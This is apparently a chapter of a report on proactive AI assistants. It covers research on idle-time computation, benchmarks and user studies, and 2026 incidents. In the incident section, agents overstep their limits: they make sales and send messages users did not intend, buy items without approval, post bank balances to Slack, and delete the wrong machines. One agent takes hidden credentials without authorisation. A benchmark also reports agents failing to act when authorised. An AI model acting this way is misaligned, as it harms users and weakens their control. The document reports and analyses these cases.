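Horvitz studied the use of idle time separately in *Thinking Ahead* (1999), which asks how a computer should spend the time between requests, a problem he called continual computation. If a minute of work now saves a minute of waiting when the request comes, then a minute spent on a request with probability *p* saves *p* minutes on average. The best policy is therefore to finish the most probable request first, then start on the next most probable, no matter how long each one takes.

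For example, say there is a 50% chance that the translator will ask for a summary of the month's work, which takes four minutes, and a 30% chance that they will ask for a payment reminder, which takes two. With five idle minutes, doing the summary first saves 4 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.3, or 2.3 minutes on average. Doing the reminder first saves 2 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.5, or 2.1. The rule assumes that half-finished work is useful and that every minute of waiting is equally annoying. If the reminder is urgent and the summary isn't, it may be better to do the reminder first.

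In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models. They split mathematics problems into a background passage and a question that came later. Before the question arrived, the model used the passage to work out facts that might be useful and wrote them down. It then needed about a fifth as much computation after the question arrived to reach the same accuracy. When several questions shared a passage, the average cost per question fell by a factor of 2.5. Preparation helped most when the question was easy to predict from the passage.

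That result also depends on what a unit of computation costs. Let *n* be the number of times the user is expected to need a piece of prepared work, *C*<sub>later</sub> the cost of doing it on request each time, and *C*<sub>now</sub> the cost of preparing it once. Preparation saves money only if

$$n \cdot C_{\text{later}} > C_{\text{now}}$$

If a single answer takes the same computation in advance as on request, *n* is the probability that the user will want it. Because *n* can't exceed 1, preparing the answer in advance never saves computation and usually wastes some. It can still save money if computing is cheaper at night, or if many questions can use the same preparation. If idle computing costs a fifth as much, preparing an answer breaks even at a 20% chance of use.

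Preparing work in advance often has benefits other than saving computation. The user doesn't have to wait for the answer, and the system can find things like the forgotten invoice, which the tester might never have asked about. But prepared work can become outdated. If a client pays overnight, a reminder drafted at 2 a.m. is wrong by morning, so the system should check the accounts again before showing the draft to anyone.

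### ProAct

Hu and colleagues built ProAct, a system that decides what to prepare between messages. In one example, the user asks it to schedule a project review for the next morning. ProAct predicts several likely needs, including slides for the review (confidence 0.90) and a summary of the project's risks (0.82). It drops predictions below 0.6 and scores the rest on relevance to the user, how much information is missing, how much the work would add to what it already has, and timeliness. The slides score 95, 80, 90 and 95, for an average of 90, which is above the threshold of 60.

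ProAct then checks its memory and searches only for what is missing. It saves the result with its sources, then either reports it to the user straight away, keeps it for a later reply, or stores it silently.

Because ProAct averages the four scores, it can act on a need that scores zero for timeliness. If the other three scores are 90, 80 and 80, the average is 62.5, which is enough for ProAct to do the work even if the meeting is over. Multiplying the scores, or requiring a minimum on each, would avoid this.

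Hu and colleagues tested ProAct on 200 invented scenarios with simulated users. They compared it with a version that only responded to requests, and with one that researched in idle time without predicting what the user would need.

| Average per scenario | Reactive | Idle work without prediction | Idle work with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns until the user had everything essential | 8.11 | 8.04 | 6.91 |
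| Turns in which the user had to ask a question | 9.14 | 9.04 | 8.08 |
| Predictable needs met in advance | 0% | 0% | 42.8% |
| Claims with no support in the facts provided | 13.2% | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| Extra tokens used | 0 | 69,800 | 111,800 |

ProAct needed 14.8% fewer turns than the reactive version, and its rate of unsupported claims was 28.1% lower. Idle research without prediction, shown in the middle column, used almost 70,000 tokens per scenario but shortened the conversation by less than 1%. Spare computing power therefore helped very little unless the system predicted what to research.

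Even with good predictions, ProAct used about 93,000 extra tokens for every turn it saved. More searching didn't reliably help. When the researchers raised the limit from 4 searches to 16 on a smaller set of scenarios, the share of needs that ProAct anticipated rose from 25% to 43%, but the number of turns levelled off while token use kept rising. The first few searches had presumably covered the obvious needs.

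A comparison with an earlier system, ProactiveAgent, makes it less clear why ProAct saved turns. ProactiveAgent anticipated only 32 of the 1,572 predictable needs, compared with ProAct's 703, but it took barely more turns (7.15 versus 6.91). ProactiveAgent could see the full list of facts for each scenario, which may have helped it answer users' questions more fully. If so, a more thorough reactive assistant might save many of the same turns without doing any work in idle time.

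The scenarios also made prediction easier. The researchers wrote them so that each need led naturally to the next. For example, someone who learns the interest rate on a savings account then asks about its fees, and someone who learns that their employer matches pension contributions asks how to enrol. All the answers were in a fixed list of facts. Real users change the subject, and an assistant that reads their email has no such list to work from.

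## How well models judge when to step in, 2024–2026

ProAct could count how many needs it met in advance because its scenarios specified those needs. With a real user, it is much harder to tell whether an assistant was right to step in.

A test of a reactive agent usually starts with a request, such as booking a flight, and checks whether the agent carried it out. Proactive work has no request to check against, so someone has to decide what the user would have wanted. Staying silent is often the right choice, but an assistant that chooses to stay silent looks the same as one that has noticed nothing.

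A bad interruption can also affect how the user responds to later ones. A user who has dismissed three useless suggestions may close the fourth without reading it. Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Proactive Agent Research Environment* that testers need a user who can react to the assistant, because people's behavior depends on what it does.

Tang and colleagues add that the benefit of stepping in has to be measured against what would have happened if the assistant had stayed silent. If the translator would have remembered the invoice an hour later anyway, a correct reminder gains only an hour. One way to measure this would be to withhold some suggestions at random and compare the results. Most of the evidence Tang and colleagues reviewed came instead from constructed examples, replayed records and short simulations.

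### Counting false alarms and missed needs

An assistant can misjudge when to step in by offering help the user doesn't want (a false alarm) or by failing to offer help the user does want (a missed need).

Suppose an assistant checks on the translator 100 times, and the translator would welcome help 20 of those times. The assistant offers help 30 times, and 16 of those offers are welcome. The other 14 are false alarms. The assistant also misses 4 needs, and it is right to stay silent the remaining 66 times.

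Its recall, the share of needs it met, is 16 / 20, or 80%. Its precision, the share of its offers that were welcome, is 16 / 30, or 53%. Researchers often combine the two into a single F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{welcome offers}}{2 \times \text{welcome offers} + \text{false alarms} + \text{missed needs}}$$

Here that is 32/50, or 64%. Simple accuracy would be misleading because an assistant that never spoke would score 80%.

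F1 doesn't count correct silence, and it weights false alarms and missed needs equally, whereas Horvitz's threshold for acting depends on how much harm each one does. F1 also depends heavily on how often people need help. If the translator wanted help half the time, an assistant that always offered it would score 67%, provided its offers were suitable whenever help was wanted.

### Learning from accepted and rejected suggestions

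In *Proactive Agent* (2025), Lu, Yang and colleagues made an early attempt to train language models to judge when to step in. They recorded people's keyboard and mouse use, clipboard contents and web browsing, and used a language model to turn the records into short descriptions of events. After each event, the assistant could suggest a task or stay silent.

Three people judged each suggestion in a set of 1,760 examples by accepting it, rejecting it, or saying that the user needed no help. The researchers trained a reward model on most of these judgements and then used it in place of human judges. It agreed with people on 92% of 120 test examples. GPT-4o did much worse, accepting every suggestion that people had accepted but also every one that they had marked as a false alarm.

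Lu and colleagues then generated 6,790 artificial events and used them to train two small models. They tested the models on 233 events from real users, with the reward model as the judge.

| Model | Recall | Offers that were false alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 98.9% | 61.8% | 55.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after training | 99.1% | 50.2% | 66.3% |
| Qwen2 7B, before training | 98.0% | 56.0% | 60.7% |
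| Qwen2 7B, after training | 100% | 50.2% | 66.5% |
| GPT-4o | 98.1% | 51.9% | 64.6% |

Training brought both small models slightly above GPT-4o, but half of their offers were still unwanted. In Qwen2, it mostly improved the content of the suggestions rather than their timing. The model's overall accuracy after training was 50.7%, and it missed no needs, so all its mistakes were false alarms. These made up 49.3% of all events and 50.2% of its offers, so it must have made an offer at about 98% of events. Its F1 score of 66.5% is almost exactly what an assistant would get by always making an offer and being right half the time.

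Feedback from the reward model made GPT-4o too cautious. False alarms fell from 51.9% to 44.7% of its offers, but recall dropped from 98.1% to 56.8%. Letting GPT-4o make three suggestions at once raised its F1 score from 64.6% to 77.7%. However, each set counted as a success if any one suggestion was acceptable, and the score didn't include the effort of reading the other two.

Some of the judgements are also debatable. In one example, a programmer connecting a payment service searches for a tutorial on logging in securely. GPT-4o stays silent because the programmer is making steady progress, which Lu and colleagues class as a missed need. Their trained model offers to summarise the search results. Some programmers would welcome that, but others would rather read the tutorial they searched for. The opposite mistake is clearer in another example, where GPT-4o-mini offers a beginner's guide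 to a code editor to someone who has only opened it.

### A randomised study of programmers

*Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people get more done with a proactive assistant and whether they enjoy having it. Scores based on recorded events can't measure either. The study had 65 students who knew how to program. Each spent 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one of three proactive versions, in random order. All the assistants used GPT-4o.

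The three proactive versions could read the student's code. Two of them waited until the student had been idle for five seconds and left at least 20 seconds between sets of suggestions, though they responded to errors immediately. One of the two could also preview its changes in the student's code. The third version left only five seconds between sets, offered five suggestions at a time instead of three, and had less guidance on what to suggest.

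| Proactive version | Increase in tests the code passed | Students who preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions only | 18.0% | 90% |
| Suggestions with previews | 12.1% | 80% |
| Frequent suggestions | 11.6% | 47% |

The version with frequent suggestions helped students about as much as the one with previews, but far fewer students liked it. Students called it "distracting" and "annoying". They opened an average of 9.5 suggestions per task, compared with 6.4 for the version with less frequent suggestions and no previews, but copied fewer of them into their code (2.1 versus 3.1). The differences in use were not statistically significant, but the difference in preference was. A company that measured only how much work people finished might therefore release an assistant that many people would switch off.

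The study doesn't isolate the benefit of proactivity, because the ordinary chat assistant could not read the student's code. One student called that assistant "pretty useless" for this reason. Some of the gain probably came from giving the model the right information, which a reactive assistant could use just as well. A fairer comparison would have given both assistants the code and let only one speak first.

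Some of the benefit seems to have come from suggestions that students would not have requested. Several said the assistant raised things they hadn't considered, and one hadn't known what to ask the ordinary chat assistant. On the tasks that involved building a larger program, a third of students with a proactive assistant wrote tests for their code, compared with 13% of those without one, though all of them had been told to write tests.

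### Five days in a real workplace

In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues followed 15 professional developers through five days of normal work. They added a proactive feature to Fleet, a code editor made by JetBrains, where two of the researchers worked. The feature offered to improve the developer's code after an unclear request to the AI, after the developer rejected an AI edit, and after a commit, which saves a finished piece of work to the project's history.

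| Moment | Offers | Developer opened the suggestion | Developer dismissed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an unclear request | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After a rejected edit | 39 | 31% | 62% |
| After a commit | 155 | 52% | Not reported |

Developers were more willing to look at comments after a commit, when they had finished a piece of work, than after a rejected edit. After a rejected edit they still didn't have what they wanted, but they usually had a clear idea of what to do next, and one said the offer of help felt "like advertisement". Someone can need help without wanting it at that moment, and neither Lu and colleagues' labels nor an F1 score separates the two.

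Developers can open a suggestion without using it. Only 27% of the developers rated the suggestions as reliable, and 47% felt comfortable accepting them. They took an average of 45 seconds to respond to code the assistant offered unasked, and 101 seconds when they started the conversation themselves. Kuo and colleagues attribute the difference to good timing, but developers may ask about harder problems than the ones an assistant raises on its own. The number of computers in active use fell from 18 to 8 by the fifth day, so the later results come from people who kept using the tool.

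This study used fixed rules to decide when to step in, and the commit rule needed no judgement from a model. For work with natural stopping points, such a rule may be enough. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026), participants rated a language-model assistant as more efficient, dependable and benevolent when its help was well timed than when the timing was wrong or random.

### PARE-Bench

Nathani and colleagues built PARE-Bench, a set of 143 tasks on a simulated phone, to test whether personal assistants can decide for themselves when to step in across many apps. In a typical task, an assistant might see a half-finished shopping list and a text from a roommate who has run out of soap, then offer to add soap to the list.

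GPT-5-mini simulates the user. It has to open apps and move between screens as a person would, while the assistant can read information from all the apps directly. At first the assistant can only read, wait or make a proposal. If the user accepts, the assistant can then act to try to finish the task.

| Model | Average success | Success in all four runs | Turns with a proposal | Proposals accepted |
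|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.1% | 16.1% | 19.1% | 67.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 42.0% | 18.2% | 12.8% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5 | 37.4% | 17.5% | 28.1% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35.1% | 11.9% | 16.5% | 71.2% |

The two best models, Claude and one other, succeeded equally often, but Claude made a third fewer proposals. GPT-5 made more than twice as many proposals as Claude and completed fewer tasks.

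None of the models was consistent. Claude completed 60.8% of the tasks at least once in four runs, but only 18.2% in all four. If every task had been equally hard, a 42% success rate would mean completing 89% at least once and 3% in all four. So some tasks were reliably easy for Claude and others reliably too hard, but its results varied between runs on about 43% of the tasks. Users would find it hard to learn when to depend on Claude.

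Many proposals came too early. For example, when the user's phone shows only the first line of an email, the assistant reads the whole message and immediately offers to schedule the meeting it mentions. The user has to open the email before deciding. Users looked for more information before deciding on 18% of Claude's proposals, 23% of GPT-5's, and 75% of those from Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough to run on a phone.

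Another small model, Qwen 3 4B, shows why it helps to measure judgement separately from execution. The simulated user accepted 64% of its proposals, nearly the same share as for Gemini 3 Flash, but the model completed only 18.5% of the tasks. Nathani and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that a small model could watch for needs on the phone and call a larger one only after the user agrees, which would also keep more of the user's data private.

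All these models date from 2025, and newer ones are much more capable. The simulated user is also a limitation. Nathani and colleagues found that changing the model that played the user didn't change how the assistants ranked, but no simulated user grew tired or became less trusting after a series of bad suggestions. The scores are therefore better for comparing assistants than for predicting how often a real person would accept their help.

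### Speaking too soon

Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models in *HALO* and had people judge the results. Their 400 scenarios cover areas such as travel, health and family life. In one case, a calendar entry for a trip might lead an assistant to check which supplies the user still needs and whether anyone has authorised buying them. What it finds might justify a reminder but not necessarily a purchase.

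Twenty experts judged whether each of 8,000 responses from ten models was acceptable and, if not, what was wrong with it. Doing nothing also counted as a response, and it was acceptable when no help was needed.

| Model | Acceptable | Stayed silent | Wrongly silent | Too early | Went too far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.9% | 30.1% | 7.4% | 10.5% | 7.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8% | 31.8% | 6.8% | 10.9% | 8.4% |
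| Grok 4.7 | 65.3% | 3.6% | 0.9% | 21.4% | 14.6% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 55.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 25.4% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51.8% | 2.5% | 0.1% | 26.3% | 14.8% |

Across all ten models, 61% of the rejected responses came too early, went too far, or both. Help came too early nearly three times as often as it came too late. Most models still nearly always responded, as Lu and colleagues had found with much older models.

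The two best models were the only ones that often stayed silent. Grok 4.7 gave acceptable help in 62.5% of its responses and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 50.1%. Gemini did better overall because it was also correctly silent in 22.8% of its responses, while Grok was correctly silent in fewer than 3%. Qwen 3.8 27B almost never stayed silent, so it never missed a need by doing so.

Gemini 3.8 Flash also searched the most, averaging 4.2 rounds per response, compared with 1.8 for GPT-5.6 Luna. This fits the idea that good retrieval helps an assistant judge whether to step in, though stronger models may simply be better at both.

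These results are more convincing because human experts, not another model, judged the responses. But the experts judged on behalf of invented people, and only one expert judged each response. Pei and colleagues also reset the scenario before each decision, so they didn't test how an assistant responds to a user it has already annoyed.

### Proactivity-Gym

Oh and colleagues built a test called Proactivity-Gym in which earlier decisions do have consequences. It has ten scenarios, each covering seven to ten simulated days, and 124 tasks in total. In one scenario, the agent helps someone called Jordan buy a computer monitor:

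1. On Monday, Jordan asks whether the monitor really costs £150. The agent should answer, but also work out that Jordan's laptop needs a £10 cable and arrange to check the stock the next day.
2. On Tuesday, Jordan has 20 minutes free. Reviewing the purchase takes ten and discussing the warranty takes 20, so there isn't time for both. Orders close at noon, but Jordan can add the warranty within 30 days. The agent should deal with the purchase now and put off the warranty until Sunday.
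3. On Friday, Jordan adds photos of the delivery, which reveal that the shop sent the wrong cable. The agent should prepare a replacement request, ask before submitting it, and explain that Jordan's spare cable will work for Saturday's class.
4. On Sunday, the price of the monitor drops by £15. If Jordan bought it on Tuesday, the agent should prepare a refund claim. If not, it should offer Jordan the new price.

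How much the agent should do on its own depends on which of three versions of Jordan it is helping. One wants to approve every change, another lets the agent save a plan but not place the £160 order, and the third lets it do both. All three want to approve claims before the agent submits them.

Oh and colleagues ran 23 combinations of model and harness through every scenario nine times, three times with each version of the user. They measured four things:

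- Task capability, from 0 to 100, combines fixed checks with AI judges' ratings of whether the agent found the right needs and did good work.
- Timing is the share of runs in which the agent dealt with the urgent task first and explicitly postponed the one that could wait.
- Depth is the share of tasks in which the agent went as far as the user wanted, and no further.
- Trust is a rating from 1 to 5, given by two AI judges who read the conversation.

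| Model and harness | Task capability | Timing | Depth | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenClaw | 67.4 | 62.2% | 50.5% | 4.15 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 62.7 | 41.1% | 54.3% | 4.35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenClaw | 57.4 | 25.6% | 51.6% | 3.95 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 50.0 | 10.0% | 51.3% | 3.99 |

Opus 5 averaged 65.1 on task capability, 51.7% on timing and 52.4% on depth across its two harnesses, the highest of the nine models on all three measures. Every other model averaged below 20% on timing.

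Opus 5's timing score was 21 percentage points higher in the OpenClaw harness than in the Claude Code harness, perhaps because OpenClaw's developers designed it for personal tasks that last for days, while Claude Code is mainly a programming tool. However, Opus 5's depth score was slightly lower in OpenClaw.

The timing scores understate how well the models judged priorities. Across all the combinations, agents gave the urgent task immediate attention 44% of the time but explicitly postponed the other task only 11% of the time. An agent that did the urgent task and said nothing about the other got no credit. This is fair when the agent has forgotten the warranty, but an agent that meant to raise it on Sunday would also have failed.

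Oh and colleagues also switched off the models' extended reasoning for the main test. When they gave GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex the most reasoning, its task capability rose from 50.0 to 58.9 and its timing from 10% to 17%, but its depth score, which measures how well it judges how far to go, hardly changed. They didn't repeat this with Opus 5.

### Too eager to speak, too slow to act

When users had told agents to go ahead without asking, the agents made no valid attempt at the task 77% of the time. Even Opus 5 made no valid attempt in 46% of these cases. Some of these failures may reflect a lack of skill, but agents were also better at matching the preferences of users who wanted to review everything than those of users who had delegated.

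This is compatible with Pei and colleagues' finding that assistants did too much. Most of the responses they collected only drew the user's attention to something, and the most common complaint was that these came too early. An assistant can be too quick to send a notification and still too hesitant to finish a job that its user has authorised. Raising or lowering its initiative overall would fix one of these problems and make the other worse.

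### AI judges and trust

The AI judges were lenient toward agents that went further than the user wanted, or not far enough. They gave Opus 5 an average of 4.72 out of 5 for being understandable and 4.60 for technical competence, although it matched the user's preferred depth only about half the time. Across all runs, their trust ratings correlated fairly strongly with task capability (0.70) but only weakly with depth (0.23).

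The two judges' results also differed on basic facts. One marked agents as having put the urgent task first in 31% of cases, and the other in 57%. Both ranked the 23 combinations in nearly the same order, so the comparisons between models are more dependable than the scores. A developer who used such judges to train an agent might reward it for good work done without permission. Lu and colleagues found a similar problem with GPT-4o, which would accept any offer of help.

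### What thirty people said

Oh and colleagues asked 24 students and six working professionals to imagine themselves as the user in 14 written scenarios.

Three scenarios concerned timing. In one, a job applicant has ten points left in their AI allowance and needs eight to finish an application due that evening. The agent could use six points now to prepare material for the next application, or wait until the allowance renews overnight. Across the three scenarios, participants would accept correct help that competed with their current work in only 26.7% of cases, but would accept help prepared overnight in 97.8%, even if they had to correct it in the morning.

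The scenarios behind that large difference made immediate help unusually disruptive, because it used up something the person needed for an urgent task. In a milder comparison, immediate help took ten minutes to review and didn't threaten the deadline or use up anything the person needed. Participants still preferred overnight work, but only 64.4% of the time. One participant who didn't prefer it said an agent working during the day can be corrected before it goes too far in the wrong direction.

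Other scenarios followed an agent through a week. In one, someone taking a language class tells the agent always to ask before adding a review session to their calendar. It asks on Tuesday, but on Thursday it adds a session without asking, in a free slot and with all the details correct. When an agent behaved well and then misjudged how far to go like this, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale. Trust rose by only 1.27 when the agent returned to good behaviour. When an agent behaved well, then badly, then well again, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, although participants rated the final action 4.71 for appropriateness.

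Participants minded unauthorised action more than unnecessary questions. They chose between an agent that obeyed the user's instructions about when to ask for approval but left out some details, and one that ignored those instructions but got everything right. When the user had asked to approve each action, 68.3% chose the agent that obeyed. When the user had told the agent to go ahead without asking, only 15.0% did, and the rest preferred the agent that asked anyway but got everything right. However, one participant stopped trusting an agent that asked twice more after being told not to.

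A test that scores each decision separately leaves out the harm a mistake does by reducing the user's trust. Suppose an unwanted action does as much harm as a wanted one does good, so that Horvitz's formula gives a threshold of 50%. If the mistake also leads the user to reject the next two useful offers, it does three times as much harm, and the threshold rises to 75%.

The sample was small, with thirty people, most of them students who already used language models several days a week. They read logs about the agents instead of using them. Each log clearly showed when the agent had acted without asking, which a busy person might not notice, and a simulated week took only minutes to read. Trust might change differently over months of real use.

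*Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) reports a more hopeful result from a one-week trial with real work. The 16 participants grew more satisfied with their proactive writing assistants as they gained experience. But they had designed the assistants themselves, including what would trigger a suggestion, and a writer can ignore a bad suggestion far more easily than a user can take back an email that an agent has already sent.

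## Unrequested actions in 2026 and the limits placed on them

By autumn 2026, millions of people had an agent that could write to strangers or spend money on their behalf. Reporters soon began to collect cases in which an agent did something its user had not wanted, most often while carrying out work the user had started.

### The keyboard sale

In September, Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto who reviews consumer technology, let Meta's agent Muse handle his listings on Facebook Marketplace as an experiment. One of them was a Logitech keyboard for CA$15. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* pieces the evening together from his screenshots:

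1. Muse agreed a price with a buyer and sent him the pickup address. The buyer said he would come between 8 and 10 p.m.
2. He reached the building at about 9:15, waited and sent several messages. Nobody came down.
3. At 9:27 an automatic reply went out from Robb's account: "Yep I'm here!" Robb knew nothing about the visit.
4. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating.
5. Muse sent the buyer an apology in Robb's name and told Robb what had happened.

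Robb at first said he had approved neither the sale nor the sharing of his address. He later reviewed the records with Meta's staff and found that he had allowed more than he realised. Muse had drafted a reply containing the pickup address and asked permission to send it. Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* reports that Robb chose "allow always" instead of "allow one time", so the reply went to everyone who made an offer. Meta's own check found no breach of its privacy rules, according to SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, though Robb said the company had promised to explain the permission more clearly.

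That explains the address, but it explains the rest less well. Robb had authorised Muse to send messages but understood that it would still check with him before accepting an offer. On Marketplace, accepting an offer is just another message, so permission to send messages includes the power to make a sale unless the harness treats the two differently. The reply about being at home is a separate fault, because Muse sent it without finding out whether Robb was in. That would have been wrong even if he had approved the whole sale in advance.

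For another item, Muse suggested that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set, a mistake that no permission setting explains. Meta acknowledged the error to the Associated Press, whose report the Los Angeles Times published as *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard*.

### A swimsuit, a dinner and a bank balance

Annica Benning, who works in communications in San Francisco, used an agent from the start-up Instinct for shopping and travel. She told The Wall Street Journal that it worked perfectly 90% of the time. After returning a swimsuit, she asked it to show her alternatives, and it sent her a link to approve its choice. She says she never approved the purchase, but the shop confirmed it anyway and she could not cancel it.

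Her explanation is that Instinct sends an approval link for anything bought with a credit card, but this purchase used store credit. If she is right, the rule should have covered all purchases, however the agent paid.

The same agent was handling her dinner reservations on a trip to New York and booked a table for one evening even though it had information that she was busy. She had it cancel the booking and ask the restaurant to waive a no-show fee of $50 per person, and the restaurant agreed.

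Shane Mac, a chief executive in Nashville, had two agents from SpaceXAI's Grok Bot: "Personal CFO", which had read-only access to his bank accounts, and "Chief of Staff", which worked in his company's Slack. An employee warned him that "Personal CFO" had posted his checking and savings balances to a team channel, along with the costs of a house project. The agent had confused chat groups with similar names, and Mac wrote afterwards that it had "handled an ambiguous instruction badly".

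Some errors were more ordinary. Muse organised a 13th birthday party for a family in Austin, texting the parents a release form and finding food that suited the guests' allergies, but it merged two invited children with the same first name into one guest. The mother knew who was coming, so she easily corrected the mistake when she checked the list.

### Reuters' report on Muse

On 18 November, Reuters published an investigation based on more than two dozen internal posts by Meta employees. Muse had been sending one employee messages about tides and fishing weather, then included the balances of a Capital One account and a Charles Schwab account. He had never connected a bank or discussed banking with it, and he feared the figures belonged to someone else. Other employees got messages about orders they had not placed and a childcare request they had not made. One reported that Muse had booked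 a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission.

Reuters could not establish whether Muse was leaking other people's data or making it up. Meta called the cases isolated, and said that many of the apparent mix-ups were invented content and that it had already dealt with them. A figure as precise as $2,722.58 isn't evidence of a leak, since a language model can produce a precise number as easily as a round one. Muse's explanations are weak evidence too. When an employee asked about an offer to contact the seller of a coffee table, Muse replied that it had pulled in details of someone else's delivery, but it could have invented that as well. Records of what text had entered each agent's context window would show whether the data was leaked or invented.

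Some evidence supports Meta's account. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta alertaron que Muse, el agente de IA, accedió a* (2026) reports that a member of the team behind Muse wrote internally in early November that the false messages seemed to come from instructions pushing the agent to write to users between sessions. These messages tended to be about uncomfortable subjects such as money and security. OpenClaw's hidden all-clear reply helps avoid this problem. In late September, a member of the same team had publicly described a similar problem as a glitch that lasted less than a day, but the posts Reuters read ran from mid-September into November.

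Muse reminded another employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service she did not recall connecting to it. Reuters, with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, asked Muse to read Signal messages on several devices. On an Android phone, Muse used its permission to see notifications. On a Mac, it combined screenshots with Apple's tools for people with disabilities. An iPhone blocked the attempt. None of this broke Signal's encryption, which protects messages as they travel between devices but not once they are displayed.

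Meta answered that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. This was narrowly true in the tests, because the testers had granted those permissions during setup. But few people who let an app see notifications would expect it to read a private conversation and bring it up later. Meta's statement also has at least one known exception. Inc. columnist Jason Aten found that Muse had copied 187,000 lines of his messages while the Mac's full disk access was switched off. A Meta spokesperson attributed this to a bug, according to Infobae.

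None of these reports says how often unrequested actions occur. The two dozen posts came only from Meta's staff, who the company says use different versions of Muse from the public. Their small number relative to more than 10 million downloads therefore doesn't show that such actions are rare.

### Data that GPT-5.6 Sol deleted

In July 2026, developers complained that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their files. OpenAI has confirmed some deletions of this kind. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which a user authorised Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Sol could not find them where it looked, so it picked machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be gone, and stopped when the user objected.

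In another case, a user asked Sol to keep a job running, but the job could no longer read its cloud files. Without the user's authorisation, Sol searched hidden folders for saved login credentials, copied them to another machine and restarted the job.

OpenAI attributes such behaviour mostly to eagerness to finish and to reading instructions permissively, treating an action as allowed unless someone has clearly prohibited it. When OpenAI had Sol and GPT-5.5 continue from the same points in past coding sessions, Sol more often did things that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI says the absolute rate was low, and advises users to supervise long coding jobs.

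Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), said that the handful of reported deletions outside the company mostly involved Codex running with full access and without its protective sandbox. To make a temporary folder, Sol would try to redefine the variable that points to the user's home folder, then delete the real home folder by mistake.

A persistent agent can go much further outside its task, as in the July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face. Reuters notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed cases of agents unexpectedly hacking other companies.

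### Which of these were proactive?

| Case | Main cause | Who started the work |
|---|---|---|
| Address sent to buyers | Permission too broad | User |
| Item offered for $100 too little | Instruction not followed | User |
| Swimsuit bought | Approval rule with a gap | User, who asked only for options |
| Balances posted to Slack | Wrong audience | User |
| Wrong virtual machines deleted | Instruction misread | User |
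| Reminder about a Signal message | Permission too broad | Agent |
| Unexplained bank balances | Probably invented content | Agent |

The Signal reminder is the clearest case of initiative. Muse found a need that its user had not mentioned, and it only made a suggestion. The suggestion may have been useful, but she was upset by how Muse had got the information.

The bank balances were also unrequested, but if Meta is right, they came from an instruction to write rather than from any need, so it seems odd to call that initiative. The swimsuit purchase is harder to classify. Buying goes beyond a request for options, so the purchase could count as proactive under Tang and colleagues' definition. But the agent had sent an approval link, which suggests that the purchase was supposed to wait and that the harness failed to block it. The Airbnb booking can't be classified without knowing what the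 employee had asked for.

A rule requiring agents to wait for a request would therefore have prevented only the last two cases in the table.

### Read-only work

The simplest limit is to let an agent read but not change anything, as OpenAI does with the background research of its dots. An agent under this limit can't buy or book anything. It also doesn't need to ask for permission, so it doesn't annoy the user with repeated requests.

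Mac's agent had read-only access to the bank, and no money moved. But it could write to Slack, which was enough to expose information. Read-only access protects information only if it applies to everything the agent can reach during a run, including services like Slack.

Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told the Associated Press that an agent with access to a credit card reads the entire transaction history within seconds, and that withdrawing access later doesn't undo what it has seen.

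### Approvals, and too many of them

Agents that can change things usually have to ask before certain actions. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says Muse checks with the user before sensitive steps such as sending an email or making a purchase. A second agent, the Sentinel, runs on the same cloud computer but apart from Muse. The Sentinel must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet, and it asks the user when it needs to. OpenAI puts its confirmation rules in the instructions that GPT-5.6 receives at the start, so the company can change them quickly, and developers can add their own.

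People who get too many approval requests stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. "Allow always" reduces the number of requests, so someone selling a CA$15 keyboard doesn't have to approve the same message to a dozen people. But it does this by removing the check, and in Robb's case it removed the check on decisions he still wanted to make.

Asking the user less often can be safer, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a user who gets 50 requests a day notices 30% of the harmful ones, while a user who gets five reads them properly and notices 90%. If the harness can pick five requests that include 80% of the harmful ones, the user stops 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of them. If the five include only 40%, the user stops 36%, which is still more than the 30% stopped by reviewing all 50. Showing all 50 would be better only if the five included less than a third of the harmful requests.

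A great deal therefore depends on how the harness chooses which actions need approval, and sorting them by tool or payment method is a poor way to choose. In the keyboard case, a sensible rule would have let Muse answer questions freely but required it to ask Robb before committing him to a price or a meeting. Robb later set a similar rule, telling Muse to check with him before agreeing to any pickup.

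Asking too many questions is also a fault. One OpenAI evaluation looks for agents that ask for confirmation to avoid a task when the request was already clear and no rule required them to ask.

Operating systems can also limit what AI does. In November, Apple tightened its Mac permissions by separating tools for people with disabilities from broader control of the device. But according to International Business Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests*, permissions that users had already granted stay in effect, so the change helps those users least.

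### Spending limits, undo and logs

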